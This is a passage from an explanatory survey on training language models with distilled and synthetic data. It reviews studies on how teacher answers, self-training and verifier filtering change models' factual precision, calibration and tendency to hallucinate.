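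*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) measures overconfidence in a teacher model and its students on multiple-choice algebra problems. The teacher had an average confidence of 74.5% but an accuracy of only 44.7%. A student trained to match its probabilities had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. A probe that read the teacher's internal state was more accurate and less overconfident than the teacher, with 52% confidence and 50.3% accuracy. A student trained on the probe's probabilities had 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy. Using the probe's probabilities instead of the teacher's thus cut the student's overconfidence from about 21 points to 6.

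Training on a teacher's text can make a student overconfident even if the teacher is well calibrated. If the teacher in the birthplace example always writes its most probable answer, the student reads "Lyon" every time and never learns that Lille was almost as likely. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), students trained only on the teacher's top choice were mostly overconfident, while those trained on its full probabilities matched its confidence more closely. Correct answers can also pass on other traits. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) found that students trained on a teacher's correct answers to unrelated science questions could pick up its readiness to accept harm.

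### Answers that the student has no knowledge to support

A teacher's correct answers can also cause errors in the student. Suppose the teacher accurately describes the career of an obscure chemist who doesn't appear in the student's earlier training data. Training on that one answer a few times will teach the student little about the chemist, but it may teach the student to answer similar questions with confident detail.

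In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, did not improve and sometimes fell. In one example, a fine-tuned model copied the layout of ChatGPT's answer, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong.

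A narrower dataset worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained students on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, accuracy rose sharply. That few examples could hardly have contained most of the test answers, so they probably helped the students use facts they already had.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) separated known from unknown facts directly. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and as it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell almost linearly.

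Training on unknown facts could severely damage what the model already knew. After training only on unknown facts until it had memorised them all, the model correctly answered just 55.8% of the test questions it had previously got right with every prompt. After training only on well-known facts, it answered 98.4% correctly. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because the model had by then learned few of the unknown facts. Removing the unknown facts from the training set also worked.

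Later work has found two kinds of harm. One is the loss of facts that a model already knows, which Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. In their experiment, accuracy on such facts fell by about 15 points as the model learned new ones. To test whether the model was simply learning to guess, in which case any unknown fact should do the same damage, they taught models which countries invented places were in, giving some places realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others random codes. A million facts about realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, but a million facts about codes cut it by 4 at most. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. Adding a training penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model, which in effect serves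 as its own teacher, reduced the 15-point loss to about 2 points.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested how a model behaves when asked about things it has never known, which that experiment does not show. They split 3,468 human-written answers from a public fine-tuning dataset into separate claims and asked the student, Qwen3 4B before any fine-tuning, several questions about each one. A stronger model then rewrote the answers without the claims that the student could not reliably recall. This removed about a fifth of the claims that required knowledge. If too little was left of an answer, the stronger model wrote a refusal instead. The table shows the results when the fine-tuned students wrote biographies of 500 people.

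| Fine-tuning answers | Refusals | Precision | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 36.0% | 5,061 |
| Limited to what the student knew | 252 | 56.2% | 2,561 |

These figures imply that false claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000. The student lost half of its true claims and more than three quarters of its false ones. It also refused more questions it should have answered.

The added refusals alone could explain this result, so Becker and colleagues ran a comparison in which every training set had the same 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary answers. When the ordinary answers contained only known claims, the student declined 214 of the 500 biographies and its precision was 51.8%. When half of the claims that required knowledge were unknown, it declined only 13 and its precision was 39.5%. When all of them were unknown, it declined 4 and its precision was 39.1%. The answers in that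 last set were somewhat shorter, which may have affected the result. Still, the same refusals had much more effect when the other answers stayed within what the student knew. This supports the older idea that training on answers beyond a model's knowledge teaches it to guess. It is also compatible with the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found, because a model can both forget facts and become more likely to invent them.

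People wrote the original answers in that experiment, so the problem is not specific to synthetic data. A strong teacher model makes the problem more likely, though, because its answers can include far more detail than a small student model knows.

### When the facts are in the prompt

The mismatch should matter much less if the facts the student needs are in its prompt. Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, trained Llama-3-8B to answer customers' questions about a Samsung television, with passages from the user manual in the prompt. They trained some versions on 534 questions from crowd workers and others on 416 questions that a model wrote about the same parts of the manual. Three people judged 100 answers from each version.

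| Training data | Answers with confabulations |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| Crowdsourced questions | 13–14 |
| Questions and answers by GPT-4o | 9 |
| Questions and answers by Llama-3-8B itself | 7 |
| The same, plus 100 examples of "I don't know" | 6 |

Model-written data came out ahead, but this does not show that models write better answers than people, because Llama-3 also wrote the answers to the crowdsourced questions, and either a researcher or GPT-4o then corrected them. The main difference was who wrote the questions. With 100 answers per version, a gap of a few confabulations could also be due to chance. The only significant improvement Lewis and colleagues report over the untrained model is that the version with "I don't know" examples gave 91 good answers instead of 75.

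The researchers think familiar wording may explain why the stronger teacher had no advantage. To test this, they made two training sets, each half from GPT-4o and half from Llama-3. One set used examples that were relatively easy for Llama-3 to predict, and the other used examples that were relatively hard. They tested the students on the crowd workers' training questions, which neither student had seen. The manual supported 91.0% of the claims made by the student trained on the easier set and 88.3% of those made by the other, a small but statistically significant difference.

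### What decides whether precision rises

Distillation is most likely to raise precision when the student has already learned the facts in the teacher's answers or has them in its prompt. The training can then improve how the student uses those facts without rewarding it for making up others. Examples of declining to answer also help, as long as the other answers use only facts the student has learned. But the student may make fewer true statements, as in the biographies, so precision can rise while accuracy falls.

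Precision is most likely to fall when a developer fine-tunes a small student on a strong teacher's detailed answers about obscure subjects. This can happen even if every answer is correct. If the developer wants to add those facts, it is better to do so in pre-training, where each one can appear many times in different wordings. Forward KL transfers both new facts and the teacher's errors much more effectively than reverse KL, so it is riskier when the teacher is unreliable.

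Most of these experiments used students with at most 13 billion parameters, which had learned far less than their teachers. This gap should be smaller when a frontier developer trains a new model on text from its previous one, because the new model's training data usually covers most of what the old one learned. The greater danger then is a mistake that both models share, since neither direction of KL divergence penalizes it.

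## Learning from the model's own answers

In self-training, a model writes several answers to each question, a scoring procedure ranks them, and the developer trains the model on the best ones. The scores may come from an answer key. If there is no key, developers can use the model itself to choose an answer. They may keep the answer that appears most often among the samples, the one the model gave the highest probability, or the one the model labels correct when prompted to check it.

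Training a model on its own answers can raise its accuracy even though it adds no outside data, because a model that favours the right answer does not always give it. Self-training makes the model give its favoured answer more often, whether that answer is right or wrong.

### Majority selection on two questions

Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first question right six times and gives one particular wrong answer the other four times. On the second, it gives one particular wrong answer six times and the right answer four times. The developer then trains the model on the majority answer to each question until it gives that answer almost every time.

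| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to the first question | 60% | nearly 100% |
| Right answers to the second question | 40% | nearly 0% |
| Accuracy on both | 50% | 50% |
| Confidence in the favoured answers | 60% | nearly 100% |
| Favoured answers that are right | 50% | 50% |

Accuracy stays the same because the gain on one question cancels the loss on the other. Calibration gets much worse, with overconfidence rising from 10 percentage points to almost 50.

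Accuracy improves if most of the favoured answers are right. Suppose the model's answers to each of 100 questions split 60–40 between two options, one right and one wrong, and the majority answer is right on 60 of the questions. The model is then perfectly calibrated. Before training, its accuracy is 52%, because it is right 60% of the time on 60 questions and 40% of the time on the other 40. After training, its accuracy is 60%, but its confidence is almost 100%. A user could have got the same 60% from the original model by asking each question several times and taking the majority answer, and the split would also have shown how uncertain that answer was.

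Taking more samples does not correct a wrong majority. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of error. The samples may misrepresent the model's real preference, or that preference may be wrong. With a 60–40 preference, 11 samples identify the favoured answer about 75% of the time, and 101 samples about 98% of the time. If the favoured answer is wrong, the larger sample makes the developer more likely to select it. Without outside information, a developer generally can't tell whether a strong majority is right.

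Reward training has the same effect in smaller steps. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analyse a reward for every answer that matches the majority. If p is the current probability of the majority answer, training that fully optimised this reward would change it to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the previous model. With β = 1, the majority answer would go from 60% to 80%, 92% and 97% in three rounds. Real training steps move only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that, whether or not the majority answer is true, p approaches 100% as long as that answer stays the same and each step makes it more likely.

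### Why the gains often do not last

He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, the majority reward worked at least as well as a reward based on the true answers. Then accuracy on other problems fell while the majority reward kept rising. They tried five kinds of self-generated score with many training settings, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. The most stable settings only delayed the collapse until about 1,000 steps.

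They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a score based on its own probabilities. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident but didn't change whether its most likely answer was right. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

Wrong majority answers appear to be the main cause of collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the majority answers became steadily less accurate before the model's performance dropped sharply. Removing the wrong ones from training kept performance stable, but a developer must know the correct answers to do that. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of wrong majority answers rises sharply with question difficulty, so the method is least reliable on the questions where a model most needs to improve.

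Limited training of this kind often helps in mathematics. Wang and colleagues trained five models on the questions from six tests, five of them mathematical, without the answers. Standard majority-vote training raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations of model and test, lowered it in four, and collapsed in three. One small model's accuracy on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

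He and colleagues found that training on a problem whose top-scoring answers were mostly wrong could still lead the model to the right answer on other problems. Mathematics problems share methods, so a model that applies its usual methods more consistently may improve on many of them at once. This does not extend to arbitrary facts, because answering more consistently about one person's birthday does not help with anyone else's.

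### Selecting claims by confidence

A majority vote needs answers that are easy to compare, such as numbers, but a biography makes many claims at once. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) therefore scored each claim separately. The researchers had Llama-1-7B write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split these into claims and turned each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays. Llama answered each question 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of those answers that matched the most common one. In a second version, the score depended on whether Wikipedia supported the claim. The researchers then trained Llama to prefer the higher-scoring biography in each pair. The table shows the average number of claims in biographies of 59 other people.

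| Score used in training | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| None (trained on all the biographies) | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| The model's own confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 |
| Support in Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 |

Selecting by confidence removed about three quarters of the false claims, but also about a quarter of the true ones. The Wikipedia check removed almost as many false claims without that loss. On medical questions, selecting by confidence raised precision only from 63.0% to 64.2%, while the Wikipedia check raised it to 70.7%.

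### Human-written text against the model's own

Tian and colleagues trained only on model-written text. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares model-written text with human-written documents as training data, using versions of Mistral, Gemma and Llama 2 with about 7 billion parameters. The topics were people, the plots of books and films, and medical terms. The human-written documents came from Wikipedia, and each model wrote ten descriptions of every topic.

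The researchers split the documents into single claims and compared two filters. The external filter kept a claim if a separate checking model found support for it in the Wikipedia article. The internal filter used a probe to predict from the model's internal state whether a claim was true. A language model then joined the remaining claims into prose, and a refusal replaced any document with none left. Every version of a document kept the same number of claims, because length also affects precision.

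The table shows the precision of the Mistral model on topics outside the training set.

| Training text | People | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
| Wikipedia text, internal filter | 66.9% | 64.8% | 64.1% |
| Own text, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| Own text, external filter | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
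| Own text, internal filter | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

The model's own text with the internal filter gave the highest precision for all three models and all three kinds of topic. It beat plain Wikipedia text by 12 to 36.5 points. Its lead over the external filter was smaller, at 0.1 to 7.9 points, but more surprising, because Wikipedia supported only 64% to 86% of the claims the internal filter kept, compared with 100% by definition for the external filter. The final test also used the same checking model as the external filter, which should have given that filter an advantage.

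One claim shows why training on less accurate text can make a model more precise. A model wrote, correctly, that the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer was a professor at the University of Halle. The external filter kept this claim, but the internal filter rejected it, which suggests that the model was partly guessing. Training on a lucky guess teaches the model to name a specific university with little basis, and it may then do the same for the next obscure geologist. The internal filter kept the claim that Raumer published books, so the model learned to stop closer to the limit of its knowledge.

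Wikipedia articles contain many true claims that a model has never learned, so they cause the same problem as the overly detailed answers that Becker and colleagues studied. Almost all the claims that the probe removed from Wikipedia text were true, yet filtering raised precision by 6 to 30 points wherever it left any text to train on. The internal filter's advantage over the external one was generally largest for rarely mentioned topics.

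Mistral's biographies became more precise, but with the best training text it also refused 29% of requests for them, up from 1%, and the average biography shrank from 63 claims to about 11. These averages work out to roughly 8 true and 2 or 3 false claims per biography, compared with 19 true and 44 false ones before training. Some of the remaining sentences contain almost no information, such as "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work." A vague sentence like this can count as fully supported, so part of the gain in precision comes from a loss of detail.

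The internal filter also depended on some outside information, because the probes were trained on claims about 151 to 250 other topics that had been checked against Wikipedia. On short trivia questions, which leave less room for vague answers, the external filter did slightly better, with 72.9% to the internal filter's 71.0% for Mistral. That difference is small enough to be chance.

### Self-checked solutions and unprompted text

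In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) removed the outside labels as well. Three Qwen3 models wrote eight solutions to each of about 88,000 questions in mathematics, science and programming, and then checked their own work. Each model tried to reconstruct the question from the solution, looked for errors of fact and logic, and judged whether the solution was correct. It repeated every check five times and rejected any solution that failed even once.

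After training on the accepted solutions, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 59.3% to 69.3% on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, from 50.8% to 60.4% on the hardest part of GPQA, and from 45.1% to 49.0% on a programming test. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 2 to 6 points on each test. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved less consistently and got slightly worse on one science test.

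Strict checking was important. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on unchecked solutions made it worse at programming. In mathematics, simply asking whether a solution was correct raised scores by an average of 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the full procedure.

The original model could get most of the same benefit without training. It scored 68.0% on AIME problems by writing and checking several solutions to each one, which took up to 168 calls to the model. The trained model scored 69.3% with one call. Training therefore seems mainly to have let the model use its existing abilities with fewer calls. Lee and Liang warn that the method can also reinforce systematic mistakes and make a model more confident in flawed reasoning. Their tests concern problem solving, so they provide little evidence about obscure facts.

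Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, let pre-trained models write freely from an empty prompt, then trained them on about 5 million tokens of their own unfiltered text. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved in reasoning, mathematics and programming, although its largest gain in mathematics faded with further training. On MMLU, which tests knowledge more directly, training it on its own text worked about as well as training it on ordinary human text. Llama-3.2-1B improved only on multiple-choice comprehension tests and became worse at programming.

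Stronger models were not necessarily better sources of training text. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved most when trained on its own text, less on text from the larger Qwen2.5-7B, and even less on text from the newer and more capable Qwen3-8B. Text from Llama often made it worse. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that self-training brings out abilities a model already has, and that text from a closely related model does this best.

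They also tested how much training text two older models, Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B, could still reproduce. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of 40,000 passages and counted how many it continued exactly. At the higher of two learning rates, self-training cut the count for ordinary text from about 184 to almost zero in the smaller model and from about 540 to 34 in the larger one. For program code, it roughly halved the count in both. The larger model's benchmark scores also rose slightly. Reproducing less training text is good for privacy, but quotations and references depend on exact wording, and the experiment does not show how they were affected.

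### When checking is easier than answering

Self-judgement improves the training text only if the model accepts right answers more readily than wrong ones. Suppose a fraction p of its answers are right, and its check accepts a fraction a of the right answers and b of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If a = b, this equals p, and selection has achieved nothing.

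Mathematics and programming often meet the condition, because following a proof is easier than finding one. Whether facts meet it depends on how well the model has learned them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. They repeatedly tested whether the models could state each fact and whether the models could tell it from a false version. The models consistently learned to tell a fact from a false version before they learned to state it.

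GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap for basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If it checked its own answers equally well, about 87% of the accepted ones would be right. It would probably do worse in practice, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores, whereas a model's own errors tend to be the wrong answers to which it assigns the highest probability.

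The gap appears only for partly learned facts. When models had seen too little about a subject, they could neither state the facts nor check them reliably, and more reasoning before the answer made no meaningful difference. This may explain why *Mind the Gap* (2024), which tested Qwen2 models on 3,610 trivia questions, concluded that such tasks may not benefit from self-improvement. Trivia questions may mostly cover facts that a model either knows well or does not know at all. Self-improvement can also fail on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anyone can verify a finished Sudoku grid, but only the largest models in that study, with 72 billion parameters, could improve their own Sudoku answers.

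When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A model that checks its own answers could therefore also let outdated statements into the next training set.

A model cannot identify an arbitrary fact it has never read, such as a stranger's birthday, by judging its own answers. These judgements can still reveal that it does not know the fact, and a developer can use them to teach it to decline the question. The developer needs a source outside the model to supply the date.

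## Filtering synthetic data with a verifier

A model that checks its own answers is limited to what it has already learned. Developers can get past that limit by using a separate verifier, such as a test, a source lookup or another model, and training only on the text it accepts. But verifiers make mistakes, letting some false claims into the training set and throwing out some true ones.

### False acceptance and false rejection

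Suppose 70% of a generator's claims are true, and a verifier accepts 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it accepts 630 true ones and 60 false ones, so 91% of the accepted claims are true. If it instead accepts 60% of the false claims, 180 of them get through and only 78% of the accepted claims are true.

The rule is the same as for a model that judges its own answers, but it is simpler when written with odds:

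odds after filtering = odds before filtering × a/b

If a verifier accepts a share a of the true claims and a share b of the false ones, filtering multiplies the odds that a claim is true by a/b. When 70% of the claims are true before filtering, the odds start at 2.33 to 1. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, they rise to 10.5 to 1, so 91% of the accepted claims are true. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, they rise only to 3.5 to 1, or 78%. A verifier that accepts 45% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones also reaches 91%, but it discards more than half of the true claims.

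Average acceptance rates also don't show which true claims the verifier rejects. In the next table, the verifier still accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones overall, but it rejects most true claims about obscure subjects because they look unfamiliar.

| | Well-known subjects | Obscure subjects | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims written | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| False claims written | 150 | 150 | 300 |
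| True claims accepted | 588 | 42 | 630 |
| False claims accepted | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Precision after filtering | 95% | 58% | 91% |

The filter removes 58 of the 100 true obscure claims, and more than two in five of the obscure claims it keeps are false. A developer who looked only at the last column would miss both problems. Rejecting a true claim does little harm if the human-written documents stay in the training set, because they still contain the fact in its original wording, but the fact may be lost if the synthetic text replaces them.

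### How good a verifier has to be

In some conditions a poor verifier is enough. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analysed a generator that gives each example one of two labels and gets a share e of them wrong. A new model then trains on the examples that a verifier accepts. With unlimited data, it becomes perfectly accurate if

e < 1/(1 + b/a)

and perfectly wrong if e is above that value, which they call the breakdown point. The condition amounts to saying that right labels must outnumber wrong ones among the accepted examples. Without a filter, a equals b and the breakdown point is 50%. The two verifiers with 20% and 60% false acceptance have breakdown points of 82% and 60%, so either would do for a generator that is wrong 30% of the time.

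The result depends on every example following the same rule. Correct labels can then outweigh wrong ones because they are all evidence for that rule. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays share no rule, so correct examples don't help a model correct a wrong one. For these facts, the level of precision in the accepted text matters more than whether it exceeds 50%.

Feng and colleagues tested the theory on a model that predicts eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix. Its usual answer was within 1% of the truth for about 20% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, the best one met that standard for 60% of matrices, but the one it ranked highest did so for only 19%, so the model often failed to identify right answers it had produced. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked predictions did worse than the original, while filtering the predictions with a perfect verifier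 nearly doubled accuracy.

The experiments also included verifiers that accepted every right answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. The new model overtook the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65, where the verifier accepted roughly half of the wrong answers. Because the generator was wrong 80% of the time, most of the accepted answers were still wrong, so training tolerated more wrong answers than the theory predicted. A wrong eigenvalue can be close to the right one, which may be why it did less damage than a wrong label.

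A more capable model is not always a better verifier. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries and kept those to which a model gave the highest probability. A fine-tuned Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but selecting with it worked only about as well as selecting at random. Selecting with Llama-2 worked better. A verifier's usefulness depends on how well it separates the given generator's good outputs from its bad ones, which a developer can measure on a labelled sample before training anything.

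### What happens over many rounds

In the theory of Feng and colleagues, the verifier makes scattered mistakes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier whose mistakes are all biased in the same direction, using linear regression, where training estimates a set of numbers that has one correct value. The verifier is built around its own estimate of that value, called its knowledge centre, and accepts an example if the answer is close enough to the one the centre predicts.

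One round of filtering has two effects. It removes some of the generator's random error, and it pulls the estimate towards the verifier's centre. If the centre is nearly right and there is enough accepted data, the new model improves. Over many rounds the pull wins. Yi and colleagues prove that after k rounds

(distance to the centre)² ≤ ρ²ᵏ × (initial distance)² + sampling noise

on average, where ρ is a constant below 1. The noise disappears if the amount of accepted data keeps growing, and the model ends up at the verifier's centre, wherever that is.

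Suppose the correct value is 10, the verifier's centre is 11, and the generator's first estimate is 7. If each round halves the distance to the centre, the estimate moves to 9, 10, 10.5, 10.75 and so on towards 11. The error falls from 3 to 1 to 0, then climbs back towards 1. The final model is better than the first but worse than the model after two rounds. A stricter verifier would move the estimate to 11 sooner but would not change where it ends up.

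Yi and colleagues trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it on its own filtered output for 40 rounds. The model improved early and then plateaued. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the gains stopped early or reversed. Their language test, on news summaries, followed the same pattern of gain and plateau, but its verifier compared each summary with one written by a person, so it had no learned errors to pass on. They also acknowledge that language may have no single correct model for training to approach. The risk from a flawed verifier still readily extends to facts with one right answer. If a developer uses the same fact-checking model for generation after generation, the models trained on the data it filters will tend to pick up its errors.

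### Strictness and selection bias

Sheen and Zhou (2026) show in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* that a stricter threshold, meant to reduce false acceptances, can increase a model's error even when the verifier measures every answer's error exactly. They too assume linear regression, and their verifier accepts any answer within a chosen distance of the truth. When training updated only some of the model's parameters, tightening the threshold first reduced the model's error and then increased it, because too few examples were left. This reversal did not appear when training updated all the parameters.

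They also found that some randomness in the generated answers helps. If the answers hardly vary, the verifier mostly accepts examples the generator already got right, and the new model learns little from them. A strict filter on factual text could have a similar effect by leaving mainly the facts that every model already states correctly.

Strict filtering is more harmful when the verifier relies on a narrow sample of real data. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider a hospital or bank that judges synthetic data by its own records. In their theory, if the data follow a bell curve and the verifier always keeps the candidates closest to a fixed target, the variety of the data shrinks towards zero, even when every generation's data stay in the pool. Accumulating data prevented collapse in experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues,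 but a biased filter can undo that protection.

The evidence from images is more mixed than the theorem. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, three standard selection methods with lopsided reference sets scored between 0.35 and 0.47 for diversity, while random selection scored 0.48. On two other collections, the same methods matched or beat random selection. Combining information from several reference sets gave the most diverse images on all three collections.

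### Filters for truth and filters for plausibility

Many filters score how probable a text is under a model, or how closely it resembles existing text, without checking whether it is true. Le classifies filters by where their information comes from. A truth filter gets information from the world, for example by running a program or looking up a date, while a plausibility filter uses the probabilities a model already assigns, which are by definition low for rare facts.

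Le tested plausibility filters on the language model OPT-125m over ten generations. Each generation's model produced 8,000 short blocks of text, and the next model trained on half of them. The last training set retained 57% of the original coverage of rarer words when Le kept a random half, but 5% when Le kept the half to which the model assigned the highest probability. Filtering by probability also made the model's output repetitive, with 267 different three-word sequences per 1,000 words instead of 940.

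Reversing the filter did not solve the problem. In simpler models trained on Darwin, a filter that favoured rare words preserved 56% of them, compared with 20% for a random half. But the models became much worse at predicting human text, because the filter also favoured garbled sentences. Rare truths and mistakes both get low probability scores, so a filter based on those scores cannot separate them.

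Le's filter experiments counted words rather than facts and did not include a truth filter. Plausibility filters can also help for a single round, as Llama-2's selection of its own summaries shows, but that experiment scored summaries by their word overlap with human ones, which is weak evidence about rare facts. It is sensible to use plausibility scores with a loose threshold to remove gibberish, and to check truth by another method.

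### Shared blind spots

A truth filter can fail if it misses the same errors that the generator makes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with text-to-image models in *What to Practice and What to Trust*. Their teacher model had been trained with rewards from a checker that located objects and compared the positions of their centres, so it counted a cup floating above a table as "on top of" the table. The teacher often drew floating objects, and a checker of the same type accepted these images as training data for a student model. A later audit found floating objects in 40 of 119 accepted images.

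Students trained on these images placed objects in contact 84.2% of the time. With a verifier that also asked a vision model whether the objects touched, the figure was 89.9%. Wang and colleagues then replaced good images with floating ones in steps:

| Floating images among the 119 | Student's contact accuracy |
|---|---|
| None added | 89.9% |
| 28% | 84.1% |
| 55% | 81.8% |
| 82% | 76.1% |

Even at the last step, images with floating objects made up less than 10% of the 1,000 training images. Scores for counting and positioning objects moved by at most one point, so a general test would not have revealed the damage. Filtering with the flawed checker even raised those scores by 5.7 points compared with training on unfiltered images. The problem arose only when the teacher often made the error that the checker missed, and the checker did no harm with a different teacher that rarely drew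 floating objects.

The same mechanism could operate in text. A text generator and a fact-checking model that learned from the same web pages may share misconceptions, and the student would then be trained on errors that the fact-checking model had approved. But the size of the effect may differ in text. A student that learns to draw floating objects can repeat the error in every picture of one thing on another, whereas a wrong birthday affects one person. The closest parallels in text are systematic errors, such as a faulty medical rule of thumb or a habit of adding precise dates to vague sources. The study also used only three training runs per condition, and models, not people, judged the pictures.

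Adding another verifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the existing one. Suppose two verifiers each accept 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and a claim must pass both. If their mistakes are independent, 81% of true claims and 4% of false ones pass, and precision rises from 91% to 98%. If both make exactly the same mistakes, precision stays at 91%.

### From proofs to opinions

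How much a verifier misses depends mainly on what it can check against.

| Text | What the verifier checks | What slips through |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step follows from the rules of logic | A formal statement that does not mean what was intended |
| Program | The outputs are right for the test inputs | Errors on inputs that no test covers |
| Arithmetic | The result matches a recalculation | False starting figures or the wrong calculation |
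| Claim about a given document | The document supports the claim | Errors in the document, and small unsupported details |
| Claim about the world | Retrieved sources support the claim | Sources that are wrong, outdated or copied from one another |
| Contested judgement | A judge agrees | The judge's own bias |

A proof checker is the most reliable of these verifiers, but it cannot check whether a formal statement matches the intended one. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many numbers p for which p and p + 2 are both prime. If a model translates this into formal language and writes "or" instead of "and", the statement becomes easy to prove, because there are infinitely many primes. The checker would correctly accept the proof, but a training document that presented it as a proof of the twin prime conjecture would be false.

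Tests of program code cover only the cases someone thought of. A function that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028 but gives the wrong answer for 2100. Recalculation is exact, but it checks only the arithmetic. The sentence "the town had 5,000 inhabitants and grew by 10% to 5,500" passes even if the town had 8,000 to begin with. The part that a verifier checks can be close to perfect while the ordinary language around it contains errors.

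### Checking claims against a document

Ordinary factual prose has no equivalent of a proof checker, so developers split it into claims that a verifier can check separately. For example, "Ada Novak, born in Brno in 1931, won the national chemistry prize" contains claims about a birthplace, a birth year and a prize. If only the year is wrong, the verifier can reject the year and keep the rest.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) describe how the main tools check text claim by claim. FActScore splits biographies into statements with one piece of information each. SAFE, which also works on other subjects, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "she" with a name, and drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. VeriScore uses the surrounding sentences to extract only claims that can be verified, and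 compares each with ten web search results. None of these steps ensures that a text is useful. When Amatya and colleagues removed supported but irrelevant claims from long answers, measured precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points, so a filter based on such scores can let through text padded with true but irrelevant claims.

Verifiers do not reliably judge whether a source supports a claim. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested verifiers on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a given document. They compared two commercial models with a system that splits claims into parts and combines the verdicts of three models. The last column applies the verifiers' error rates to text in which 70% of claims are supported.

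| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Precision after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 89% | 33% | 86% |
| Model B | 88% | 34% | 86% |
| Three models combined | 82% | 23% | 89% |

Hobbs and Hinson sell the combined system, but its average score only matched that of the best single model on the public leaderboard, so these figures are fair for late 2026. The two single models accept about a third of the unsupported claims, and even the combined system accepts slightly more than the 20% in the opening example.

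Long texts with one wrong detail are especially hard to check. On summaries of news articles, Model A caught only 21 of 57 unsupported claims. The combined system caught 33, often because it examined a summary one sentence at a time. But it was also more likely to reject a fair paraphrase. It accepted 71% of the supported claims from Wikipedia, while Model A accepted 88%.

Developers who want very few false claims in their text can require more agreement between models. When Models A and B both rated a claim as supported with high confidence, they were right 98.7% of the time. Accepting only those claims would have kept just about a quarter of the supported claims in the benchmark. This rule suits developers who can generate as much text as they need about well-covered subjects, but it is a poor choice for preserving rare facts.

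Requiring agreement with a weak verifier can introduce more errors than it corrects. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested three open language models and a smaller type of model, which classifies whether one text follows from another, on scientific claims. Requiring the two types to agree corrected 11 to 77 wrong verdicts per language model but overturned 133 to 178 correct ones.

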